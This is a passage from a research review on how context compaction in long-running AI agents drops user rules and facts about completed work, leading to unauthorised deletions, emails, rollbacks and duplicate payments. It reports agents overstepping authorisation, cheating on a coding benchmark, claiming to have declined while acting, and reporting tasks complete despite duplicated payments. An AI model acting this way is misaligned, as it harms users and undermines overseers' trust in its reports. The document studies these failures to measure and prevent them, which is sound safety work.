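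The 100 sessions came from just 20 runs. Each run produced one summary, and the agent continued from it five times, after slightly different prompts such as "Continue." Only five summaries kept the rule, so the gap between 37% and 8% could partly reflect other differences between those five and the remaining 15.

The period before compaction isn't a proper control either. It is the first part of the same 20 runs, and zero deletions in 20 runs would be compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The agent was also at an earlier stage of the job. Compaction came before it could have read more than about two thirds of the mailbox, and an agent collecting suggestions is more likely to start acting on them once it has finished reading. A proper control would let the same runs continue with the full context, but this mailbox was too big for the model's context window.

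Sessions with and without the reminder used the same summaries, mailbox and prompts, so the comparison is properly matched. Restoring the rule with the reminder cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half. All the deletions were reversible, though, because the tool only moved messages to the trash.

Wang and colleagues ran another test that does include a full-context control. They took six of the constraints from their test suite and placed them in tool-using histories of about 100,000 tokens. The model then received a request that put the constraint to the test, and could either reply or call a tool:

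| What the model saw | Responses that followed the constraint |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the constraint | 31.8% |
| Summary with the constraint added at the end | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model followed the constraint barely more often than if the user had never given it. In one case, the user had forbidden the agent to send emails and then asked it to email Sarah to say they would be late. The agent should have written a draft, but it sent the message.

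The second and fourth rows are also relevant to dilution. The model broke the constraint about a quarter of the time when the constraint was far back in a long history, but almost never when it came just before the request. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the constraint's position also changed, and a constraint from an earlier task could have looked out of date.

### Why repeating the rule didn't prevent every deletion

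Wang and colleagues describe two of the failures that followed a reminder. In one, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself, then deleted a message. In the other, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight messages. Since both agents wrote something about approval, neither failure looks like simple forgetting.

The summary may have been part of the problem, because in one session it described a request for suggestions as a job of deleting promotional mail and spam. An agent that reads this and is then told to "keep going" could reasonably conclude that the user wants the messages deleted. Adding the original rule creates a contradiction that the agent has to resolve.

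Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied summaries that include permissions the agent does not have. Two small models worked on simulated record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, and a separate ledger recorded what they were allowed to do. One summary included a colleague's approval to rename a folder but omitted that he had later withdrawn it. Such errors were rare, appearing in about 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. But when agents continued from 30 of these summaries, they acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs. The number fell to 7 when Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, and to zero when agents had the full history. A later set of runs showed a smaller fall with the filler, from 17 to 11 of 48, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

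Chu also planted false approvals. Agents took the tempting action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding an accurate statement of their permissions only lowered this to 42 runs, while replacing the false approval with filler lowered it to 1. If larger models behave similarly, a harness that repeats the user's rule after compaction should also check that the summary doesn't contradict it.

Notes that an agent saves for later tasks can cause the same problem. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked an agent to delete a scheduled job and, when it asked for confirmation, replied, "Just do it." The agent then saved a general note not to ask for confirmation before destructive or irreversible actions, although the user had approved only that one small deletion.

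The 13 sessions have other possible explanations. The script repeated the rule only once, and the context could then grow back to 100,000 tokens, so the rule could have been diluted. This model might also sometimes have deleted mail late in the job even with the full context. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Removing a rule and putting it back

*Governance Decay* offers a more controlled test, a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each of its nine tasks begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A series of harmless requests follows, then one that the agent can't fulfil directly without breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's tool call for the prohibited action, for example by looking at the recipient's address.

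Seven models did each task three times under each condition. With the rule in the full context, they never broke it. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 4%. Without any rule, the models took the prohibited action 47% of the time, so the tasks did tend to elicit it.

Violations depended on whether the rule survived in the summary. Across five of the models, violations occurred in none of the 90 runs where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These figures include runs in which the researcher added material designed to get the rule dropped. A smaller check using only ordinary compaction found almost the same rates, 0% and 40%.

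This split alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations, since a summary that drops the rule may be worse in other ways. The paper therefore includes a direct test with GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and 0% of the time when the rule was restored to the same summary. Because the two summaries differed only in the rule, this is the paper's best evidence that losing a rule causes forbidden actions.

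Ying and colleagues independently found the same thing with five models, only one of which, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was also in the ConstraintRot tests. Their agents did ordinary jobs in ten areas, from customer refunds to credential management, under time pressure but always with a safe way to finish. Agents crossed the limits on their authority in 62% of 250 runs when a scripted summary left those limits out, and in none of 250 runs when the limits stayed in the context. In the four areas with the highest violation rates, the researchers also tested a summary that kept the limits. Agents crossed them in none of 100 runs, compared with 87% of runs in those areas when the summary left them out.

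The scripted summaries did more than omit a prohibition. In one task, the operator asked the agent to prepare a plan for rolling back a failed software release and told it not to carry it out. The summary gave the objective as recovering the service and mentioned that a rollback target was available. An agent given only this summary has a broader job than the operator intended, and rolling back the release is an obvious way to do it. A summary that still said "prepare a plan" might have produced far fewer violations, even without the prohibition. The experiment shows that keeping the limits is enough to prevent the violations, but it probably exaggerates the effect of losing one sentence.

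In an earlier experiment by Ying and colleagues covering six other areas, agents with a forbidden tool available crossed the limits in 9% of runs even when the rules were intact, and in 55% when the rules were missing.

### Summariser and agent

In most harnesses, the same model writes the summary and continues from it, so a model with many violations could be bad at either job. *Governance Decay* separates the two by giving each of three models the summaries written by all three. The table shows how often the agent broke an organisational rule:

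| Who wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM did well in the main test because its summaries kept the rules. When DeepSeek wrote the summaries instead, GLM broke the rules in more than half of the runs. A developer who tests only whether an agent follows the rules in its context could therefore pick a model that passes but breaks the rules when another model, or another version of the harness, summarises its context.

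The paper concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure, but the table doesn't quite support this. With the same set of DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in 14 of 15 runs and Claude in 5 of 15, a difference too large to easily attribute to chance. The summariser determines whether the agent sees the rule, but agents that don't see it can still differ in how cautious they are. Ying and colleagues also found that, given the same summary, which omitted a ban on suspending accounts, one model asked the policy lead for approval and another suspended five accounts at once.

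### Which irreversible actions are at risk

ConstraintRot's rules are of two kinds. Five are organisational rules that a model couldn't guess, and four are norms that most models already hold from training. Compaction raised violations of the first kind by 50 percentage points on average and of the second kind by only 6:

| Prohibited action | Kind of rule | Increase after compaction |
|---|---|---|
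| Sending an email in a language other than English | Organisational | +67 points |
| Emailing someone outside the company | Organisational | +62 |
| Sending a status report by email | Organisational | +43 |
| Spending more than $100 | Organisational | +43 |
| Deploying outside the approved region | Organisational | +33 |
| Dropping a production database | Already held | +14 |
| Reading a secret access key | Already held | +10 |
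| Disclosing a customer's social security number | Already held | 0 |
| Turning off audit logs | Already held | 0 |

A model that has lost the rule about production databases may still refuse to destroy one, because its training taught it that doing so is dangerous. But training could not have taught it that this company wants status reports sent by some route other than email, so once the summary drops that rule, emailing the report is the helpful thing to do.

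An agent that has lost a rule is therefore most likely to break it with irreversible actions that look routine. Emailing a contract to an outside lawyer is normal office work that only the company's rule makes wrong, but the agent can't take the email back. The same is true of making a purchase over the user's limit, or deleting old promotional mail when the user wanted to see the list first. An agent may do any of these without hesitation even if it would balk at wiping a disk.

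The lower figures for drastic actions are not very reassuring. The 14-point increase for production databases comes from 3 violations in 21 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 36%. Losing a production database is also far worse than sending an email in Spanish, so it may account for more of the expected damage even if it is unlikely.

Some drastic actions don't trigger a model's caution. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, agents that had lost their limits rolled back a live system in all 25 runs of that task. They disabled user accounts in 80% of runs and placed binding orders with suppliers in 80%, but permanently purged records in only 28%. Models may treat "permanently purge" as dangerous and "roll back" as a repair. How natural an action seems as the next step may matter more than how much harm it can do, but the tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

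Newer models can also be more cautious without a rule telling them to be. GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, made unauthorised transactions only slightly more often without its confirmation policy than with it, whereas the older Sol made about five times as many without it. ConstraintRot tested older and mostly smaller models, so the newest models may do less damage after losing a rule. They still can't follow a private rule that appears in neither their context nor their training, unless they ask.

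### Short summaries and forced choices

ConstraintRot's 30% figure is a poor estimate for ordinary use because the histories were only a few thousand tokens long and the harness compressed them into very short summaries. Most real harnesses allow summaries of several hundred words. When the researcher limited summaries to 300 words, 88% of rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% of rules survived and the violation rate was 28%.

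But real harnesses also compress much longer histories, and Wang and colleagues found that summaries of several hundred tokens omitted most rules when the history was 100,000 tokens long. ConstraintRot's short summaries could therefore lose a realistic share of rules by coincidence. Its violation rate once a rule is lost transfers better to real harnesses, because that rate depends less on how the summary came to omit the rule.

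That rate also has problems. The agent had instructions to finish with a single tool call, so it had little room to look around or ask a question first. The benchmark also supplied everything needed to carry out the prohibited request, and the tools had no real effects. An agent in a real mailbox might notice a warning or an earlier message that would make it stop, but it might also perform the prohibited action fifty times instead of once.

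Many of the comparisons use few runs, with 27 per model in each condition and 15 per cell in the comparison of summarisers. Two models had more violations after compaction than when the user had never stated a rule, and the paper suggests that a compacted rule can be worse than none. The larger gap, DeepSeek's, is about 16 violations against 10, which could easily be chance. For all seven models together, violations were more common with no rule than after compaction.

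Repeated compaction and different harnesses may increase violations. *Governance Decay* reports that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 14 of 20 runs, although it had broken none in the main test, where it used its own summaries.

### Cheating before and after compaction

Long runs with stronger agents give much weaker evidence that lost rules matter. Salle and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction. Their more detailed analysis supports this for only one of the three models. The table shows when each cheating run first broke a rule, leaving out runs that they couldn't date:

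| When the run first broke a rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Later, with the rule still in the latest summary | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Later, with the rule missing from it | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 therefore did most of the early cheating mentioned in the first section. It typically started within the first 30 steps of a run of about 1,400, while the rules were still in its context. Claude was also the best of the three models at keeping rules in its summaries, which shows that a model can retain rules well and still break them.

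In 15 of the GPT models' 21 cheating runs, the model first broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. This is only weak evidence that constraint loss led to the cheating, because the models' summaries dropped most of the rules at nearly every compaction, so a violation at a random moment would probably have followed a missing rule too.

To deal with this, Salle and colleagues looked at each rule after each compaction and left out runs in which the agent had cheated before the first compaction. Agents broke missing rules before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), and surviving rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). This difference could easily be due to chance. All 26 violations were of the ban on using the internet.

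These rates are much lower than ConstraintRot's 38% because the two tests count different things. ConstraintRot always follows the loss of a rule with a request to break it. On ProgramBench, the agent might not need the internet between one compaction and the next, and the test counts that as obeying the rule. So only ConstraintRot's rate estimates how often an agent breaks a lost rule when it has a reason to.

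The real coding sessions from SWE-chat allow a comparison closer to that. Salle and colleagues checked whether agents broke instructions after compaction. They excluded instructions that never became relevant again, which removed half of those the summaries had dropped. Agents broke 7 of the 24 remaining dropped instructions (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). This difference could also be due to chance.

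The gap was wider for instructions about how to work, which would include asking before deleting. Agents broke 4 of the 7 that the summary had dropped and 3 of the 19 it had kept. The difference is suggestive, but the sample is very small and this was only one of several types of instruction compared. There was no such pattern for instructions to leave something alone, where agents broke none of the 6 that were dropped and 1 of the 19 that were kept.

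These sessions give a very rough estimate of how often compaction leads to a violation. Users gave 39 instructions about how to work, and the summaries dropped 14. Seven of those became relevant again, and the agents broke four. They would have broken about one of the seven anyway, judging by how often they broke preserved instructions. Losing the instructions therefore led to perhaps three extra violations among the 39, or about 7% per compaction. The risk of a careless irreversible action would be lower, because agents or users can usually fix the results of breaking an instruction about how to split up a coding job.

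## What happens when an agent loses track of the state of its work?

An agent can remember every rule it was given and still do damage because it has a fact wrong. Suppose the mailbox agent's summary preserves "do not delete anything until I confirm" word for word but also includes the false claim that the user has confirmed. Repeating the rule won't help, because according to the summary the agent already has permission.

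State loss is the loss of facts such as what the agent has already done, which copy of the data is live, what it has verified and who authorised what. The agent can often look up a lost fact again, unlike a lost rule, but it does so only if it has a reason to. A false statement in a summary looks just like a true one, so the agent may not realise it needs to check.

### How a wrong fact leads to an irreversible action

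Suppose the user also lets the mailbox agent pay invoices. It pays a plumber $900 just before the harness compacts the context, and the summary still lists the invoice under next steps. The agent pays it again. The user authorised paying this invoice, so a rule against unauthorised payments might not stop the second payment. Checking the account's recent transactions first would have prevented it.

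In another run, the agent saves ten years of photo attachments to a folder called "temp_photos", and the user then confirms that it can delete the original messages. After the agent deletes them, the folder holds the only copy of the photos. If the summary records the folder's name but not that it holds the only copy, the agent may delete it during final cleanup, as a well-behaved agent normally would with temporary files.

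Or the agent asks whether it may delete 40 expired coupons, and the user replies, "Yes, delete them." The summary shortens this to "user approved deletion", and an hour later the agent permanently deletes 200 old messages. What the user approved is harder to check than the other two facts, because the approval may exist only in the conversation. Unless the harness keeps a separate record, the agent has to ask again.

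An agent can also exceed an approval without a faulty summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how an agent that retries, changes its plan or restarts after a crash can repeat an action that was approved only once. Rewinding the conversation creates a similar problem, because it removes the agent's record of sending a message but does not undo the sending.

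Some actions are safe to repeat. Archiving a message twice has the same effect as archiving it once, a property programmers call idempotence. Paying an invoice isn't idempotent, and neither is "delete the oldest 200 messages", which removes 400 if the agent runs it twice.

### Compaction when the facts can be looked up

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested state loss on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone, shopping, payment and other apps. An agent there can look up most facts again after compaction, so permanent loss of information shouldn't explain many of its failures. The researchers used OpenClaw's summary prompt and compacted whenever the history passed about 4,000 tokens. The model MiniMax-M3 attempted each of 168 tasks twice:

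| Result | Full context | With compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 94.0% | 83.3% |
| Tasks solved both times | 77.4% | 59.5% |

Compaction reduced consistent success more than best-case success. A follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in two models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. As the researchers shrank the context, the share of tasks the agents solved in all three attempts fell much faster than the share they solved at least once.

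Part of this is arithmetic. If the chance of solving a task falls from 95% to 85%, the chance of solving it three times in a row falls from 86% to 61%, while the chance of solving it at least once in three tries stays above 99%. The pattern still suggests that compaction made many tasks less reliable without making them impossible. This lower reliability matters for irreversible actions, because trying again can fix a failed search but doesn't recover a payment sent to the wrong person. One successful trial run is also weak evidence that the next will succeed.

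To find out why the agents failed, the first study took runs that had reached their last step and rebuilt the context in different ways. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent chose to finish in 44.6% of samples with a summary and 66.6% with the full history. An agent that doesn't recognise a job is finished may repeat part of it. The researchers also restarted agents from the same point with and without compaction. Compaction added about 11 blocked or failed actions per 100 first steps, and the agents repeated more of their earlier calls over the next few steps.

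Min and colleagues suggest that a summary turns a sequence of actions and results into a flat description, which makes it harder for the agent to tell where it is in its work. In their initial tests, dropping the oldest turns worked at least as well as summarising at every context size except the smallest. The results were mixed on the 168 tasks in the table, where summaries did better than dropping turns for MiniMax-M3 (71.4% against 63.7%) but worse for Kimi K2.7 Code (46.1% against 58.3%).

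### A few bad summaries

The follow-up measured the effect of individual compactions. At each of 197 compactions, Min and colleagues restored the apps to their state at that moment, then ran the agent to the end nine times with the original context and nine times with the summary. The summary made the remaining work longer in 151 cases, usually by a few steps. It lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points in only 11.

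The damage was therefore concentrated in about one compaction in 18. Even if several compactions cause nothing worse than repeated searches, the next one could still produce a disastrous summary. Harmful compactions also occurred in successful runs, so a good final result doesn't show that every summary was sound.

One of the harmful summaries came from a task to find how much money a user had received from coworkers. The agent had found 36 payments totalling $1,676 but hadn't yet checked which senders were coworkers. The summary left out the restriction to coworkers and presented $1,676 as the answer. With the original context, the agent checked the user's contacts and gave the right answer, $786, in all three attempts. With the summary, it submitted $1,676 in two of three attempts. The contacts were available throughout, but nothing in the summary indicated that the agent still needed to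 check them.

In another case, a task covered only payment requests from coworkers and friends, but the summary widened it to all pending requests. An agent approving requests based on that summary could send money to strangers, and no gap in the summary would alert it to the error.

These contexts were far smaller than the 180,000 tokens that the mailbox agent accumulates before compaction, so the failure rates may not carry over to ordinary use. The losses also depended on how the model wrote its summaries. When the researchers revised the summary prompt using evidence from harmful compactions, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 78.6% to 84.7%, about the same as with the full context.

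### Repeating completed work

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe training a model at Tencent to carry out long tasks through a computer's command line. In one training campaign, the context budget didn't match the length of summary that the harness requested, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the agent's history failed. The harness fell back on a short fragment of that history. Agents repeated work they had already completed, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limits.

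The campaign had no matched comparison, and the model was changing as it trained, so the failed summaries may not account for all eight extra turns. Yang and colleagues warn that longer runs can also reflect useful extra work. But the repetition suggests that one loss of state can lead to another, because repeated work adds to the transcript, which can trigger another compaction and lose more of the record.

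If a developer responded to the longer runs by penalising length, the faulty summaries would stay in use. Repeating a command in a disposable test environment mainly wastes time, but it would be much more dangerous for an agent that pays invoices, because the agent could pay the same invoice twice.

### When a stored claim gains authority

An agent can also remember a claim correctly but forget who made it. Suppose a shop's email says the user wants all receipts older than a year deleted. If the agent stores this as "the user wants old receipts deleted", it has turned the shop's claim into an instruction from the user.

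Shah and Kathrotia (November 2026) call this "authority collapse" and report that it occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. The figure comes from *When Memory Becomes Authority* (August 2026), for which Zhan, Guo and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came from the user and in the other from a source that couldn't authorise its later use, such as a third-party report. Seven models turned the histories into lasting memories, using seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from popular memory systems.

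Collapse happened at least once in each of the 48 combinations. On average, it happened in 17.8% of the cases where the user hadn't authorised the claim, with rates in those combinations ranging from 2.6% to 44.3%. The one exception avoided the error only by storing none of the unauthorised claims. Across all combinations, the models left out 74% of such claims. When they stored one, they gave it too much authority about two-thirds of the time.

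Zhan and colleagues also tested what agents do with memories that no longer state their source. Agents could no longer tell from the memory whether the user had authorised the action, and they took it in 50.3% of the cases where the user hadn't and 49.4% of those where the user had. When the wording of the memory kept the source, agents still took the action in 40.5% of the unauthorised cases.

In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, agents took unauthorised actions in 59 of 350 cases. Shah and Kathrotia report that adding a separate label for each memory's authority reduced this to zero, but that result applies to one chosen set of models. In the test with seven models, some unauthorised actions remained even with correct labels, and GPT-5.4 mini still took them in 33.1% of cases when the memory's wording omitted the source.

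These memories carried over between tasks, so the results don't directly measure compaction within a run. In Chu's experiments, described in the previous section, at most 1.3% of ordinary summaries contained false permissions. Zhan and colleagues built every history around a claim whose authority could be overstated, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Evidence of actual harm

Most of these studies measure failed or repeated work, or unauthorised calls to simulated tools, rather than irreversible harm. Min and colleagues acknowledge in their first paper that their measure of blocked and repeated actions "may not capture silent state corruption". In their follow-up, they leave irreversible environments to future work because their method depends on repeatedly restoring the same state.

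*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. An agent on AppWorld often writes a block of code that takes several actions. If the code crashes partway through, the earlier actions have already taken effect, but the agent receives only an error and has to work out which ones did. The 13,988 recorded runs included 1,897 crashes in which the code had apparently changed something first, about one for every seven runs. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent issued the earlier actions again.

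They then examined a sample of 200 crashes and confirmed from the apps' databases that 145 had left a job half done. The agent's next actions caused harm in 30 of the 143 cases where they could judge the outcome. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they put the rate at about 25%, with a plausible range of 16% to 34%. The agent repeated an effect in 20 of the 30 cases, destroyed existing data in four, such as the contents of the user's shopping cart, and made a wrong new change in six, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30, the damage was still there at the end of the run.

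This is good evidence that agents with an uncertain picture of their own work often make things worse. It is much weaker evidence about context growth, because the uncertainty came from a crash that had just happened. A wrong order can also be an ordinary planning mistake. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from a simulated shop, and only 9 of the 200 sampled crashes involved models from 2026. By contrast, Trofimov and Novikov cite a study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, in which no run changed a shared or third-party system.

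*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested the double payment more directly, using nine recent models and simulated services for billing, email and other work. The instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once, and Li introduced faults such as request timeouts. When the agent could immediately check whether the action had gone through, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

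However, when the first request was only delayed, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. A lost payment and a delayed one look identical until the delayed one arrives, so any agent that eventually resends a lost payment will also resend one that is delayed long enough, unless it knows the longest possible delay.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate actions. It is an identifier attached to a request, and the service carries out requests with the same key at most once. When Li made keys available for every action, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agent has to reuse the same key when it retries, though. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, one model kept inventing new identifiers for the same operation, which would prevent the service from recognizing the retries. If the harness stored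 the key, the agent would not have to keep it in context.

The strongest models did well on the easier fault because the record of their attempt was still in context and they could check the result. Li didn't test long contexts or compaction, but if compaction removes that record, the agent may treat the payment as new and never check. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the user could easily miss the second payment until it was too late to cancel.

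## How could the effect of context growth be measured?

Most of the experiments described so far test one or two of the possible causes. A single experiment could separate the causes if every run ended in the same decision and only the history before it changed.

Suppose the mailbox agent has just listed 200 old promotional messages and has a tool that deletes messages permanently. In their opening message, the user told the agent not to delete anything until they confirm. They haven't confirmed, and their latest message is only "keep going". It would be careless for the agent to delete the messages now instead of showing the user the list and asking.

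Each run contains one such decision, so a long history can't raise the risk just by giving the agent more chances to err. Researchers would put the decision after five different histories and keep the last few steps identical. The rates below are invented:

| History before the decision | Is the rule in the context? | Runs with a careless deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Short: the user's instructions and the last few steps | Yes | 2% |
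| Long, padded: 150,000 tokens of neutral text | Yes | 3% |
| Long, full: 150,000 tokens of real mailbox work | Yes | 5% |
| Compacted: a summary of that work | Only if the summary kept it | 14% |
| Compacted, with the rule restored | Yes | 6% |

The rule is in both the short and full histories, so the rise from 2% to 5% between them is due to dilution. The padded history shows that length alone accounts for one of those three percentage points. The other two come from the transcript's content, such as hundreds of messages that the agent archived without asking.

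The two compacted histories use the same summary, so the 8-point gap between them measures the effect of constraint loss. The remaining 4-point gap is between the short history and the compacted one with the rule restored. Both contexts are short and contain the rule, so something else in the summary must cause this gap. For example, the summary may include a statement that the user approved the deletion.

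The estimate of dilution is imperfect because an agent can also lose track of its work in a long, full history. The agent's reasoning would help separate the two effects, since an agent that writes "the user has approved this" when the user hasn't is mistaken about a fact.

The position of the restored rule also matters. Wang and colleagues added it at the end, and the model followed it more reliably there than in the full history. This tests a possible remedy, but it doesn't separate the effect of restoring the rule from that of making it recent. To isolate constraint loss, researchers should put the rule where it appears in the short history, before the summary.

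A sixth history, with no rule at all, would show how much the rule was doing in the first place. Wang and colleagues use such a baseline to calculate "effective retention":

(compliance after compaction − compliance with no rule) / (compliance with the rule restored − compliance with no rule)

With the compliance rates from their tool-calling test, given earlier, this is (31.8 − 27.8) / (99.7 − 27.8), or about 6%, so compaction removed nearly all of the rule's effect. To create the baseline without the rule, researchers have to start with a history that never contained it, then insert it for the other conditions. They can't just cut the rule out of a real transcript, because the agent's later work already reflects it.

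### Real histories or filler?

Real conversations provide the most realistic long histories. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) explains the method behind OpenAI's Codex simulation, in which a new model rewrites the last turn of a real conversation. To study context growth, researchers could have a model do this at several points in one run, or at a single point with different amounts of old material removed.

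Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But their forecast for one behaviour was 21 times too low. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from using conversations with an older model. Errors of that size could easily hide a doubling of risk. Comparing one simulation with another, as OpenAI does in the GPT-5.6 system card, should cancel some of these errors.

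Long jobs tend to be harder, so researchers should fork the short and long versions from the same run. But a new model that continues an older model's transcript may imitate the older model's habits.

Filler is easier to produce and control, but hard to make neutral. Wang and colleagues built their long chats by repeatedly adding the most similar unused conversation, but the result was still a string of separate conversations. In Gamage's experiment, the neutral tool descriptions averaged 620 tokens each and the cloud-computing ones 482. The neutral descriptions were longer, so the mismatch can't explain why they had less effect, but a similar mismatch could create a false effect of length in another experiment.

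A study needs both kinds of history because a history's content can affect behavior even when its length doesn't. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that reuse records of their past tasks. Adding those records made the agents less safe, but adding the same amount of ordinary instructions did not. Neutral filler also leaves out the agent's own mistakes, so an experiment that used only neutral filler would miss any effect they have. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success fell faster with task length than a constant error rate would predict, and attributes this to agents persisting in early errors, though harder tasks could also explain the result.

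### Simulated tools or a sandbox?

A sandbox is the better choice for a mailbox because researchers can copy a small mailbox and reset it before every run. Wang and colleagues built their mailbox mostly from the published emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Deletions take effect inside the sandbox, so an agent that checks whether a message still exists gets a consistent answer.

Researchers can't easily copy a whole company's software, so OpenAI has a model write the results that the tools would have returned. Williams and colleagues tested how realistic these simulations were by showing another model a real run and a simulated one and asking which was real. At first, it picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. With these, the judging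 model picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI reports 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A plausible simulation may still be unsuitable for studying state loss. Suppose the agent paid an invoice earlier, but the simulator generates a list of transactions that omits that payment. If the agent pays again, the cause is the simulator's error.

### Grading the decision

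The most reliable way to grade a deletion is to compare the mailbox before and after it. Looking only for calls to the deletion tool would miss an agent that removed messages some other way. The grader also needs to check the deletion against exactly what the user authorised. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a case in which a user let Sol delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on them. A grader that checked only whether the user had authorised a deletion, not which machines it covered, would have passed this run.

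A judging model can handle less clear-cut cases, but its errors matter when accidents are rare. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe runs, true rates of 2% and 4% become about 3% and 5%, so a doubling looks like a rise of two thirds. Judges can also disagree with each other in far more than 1% of cases. *Governance Decay* used three models to judge whether summaries still contained a rule. Pairs of judges agreed only 62% to 83% of the time, partly because one judge classified every summary as having lost the rule.

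Researchers also have to decide which actions count as irreversible. *Can You Undo It?*, from November 2026, offers five classes, which might apply to the agent's work like this:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Listing messages |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Archiving a message |
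| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Paying a deposit that is refundable for a small fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deleting messages that only an administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall, recover or compensate for the effect | Emailing a contract to an outsider |

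The class depends on the action's details and on what has been saved, so a tool's name isn't enough to determine it. In the paper's tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Undoing an action can also do new damage. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work in every test. Similarly, restoring last night's copy of a mailbox could erase this morning's messages.

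These labels still need human judgement. The paper's draft list classifies 536 tools. A reviewer rated 148 of them, giving 75 the same class as the draft and most of the others a higher one. The reviewer was also a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had suggested, so independent reviewers might agree even less.

Researchers should therefore label every action before they see the results, describe what backups exist, and try to undo the action. The count of careless irreversible actions should include R3 and R4. Researchers should report R2 separately, because people will disagree about what cost is acceptable.

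### Counting needless questions

An agent could get a perfect safety score by never deleting anything, so each decision needs a matching version in which the user has confirmed the list of items to delete and the agent should go ahead.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built this way. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and one that decides at random whether to act has an expected score of at most 25%.

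The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, but their errors differed. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and 65.4% of those where it shouldn't, while Claude was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a single score can hide whether an agent is too bold or too timid.

In the five-history experiment, the twins would also help explain a rise in careless deletions. Agents that delete more without permission in long contexts, and also ask more when they already have it, are probably confused about what the user wants. If they delete more but ask less, they have become more willing to act. Compaction could also drop the user's confirmation, in which case asking again would be annoying but safe.

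A question from the agent should count as caution only if it comes before the action. In 115 of the runs where Liu and colleagues' agents should have held back, the agent claimed to have declined but had taken the action or delivered the result it should have withheld. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A judge that read only the final message could mistake such behavior for caution, so Liu and colleagues also check the record of tool calls.

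### How many runs?

Rare accidents require many runs. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, researchers need about this many runs in each condition:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal (a two-sided test) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 runs per condition, or 5,700 for all five histories. Other pairs of rates give very different numbers:

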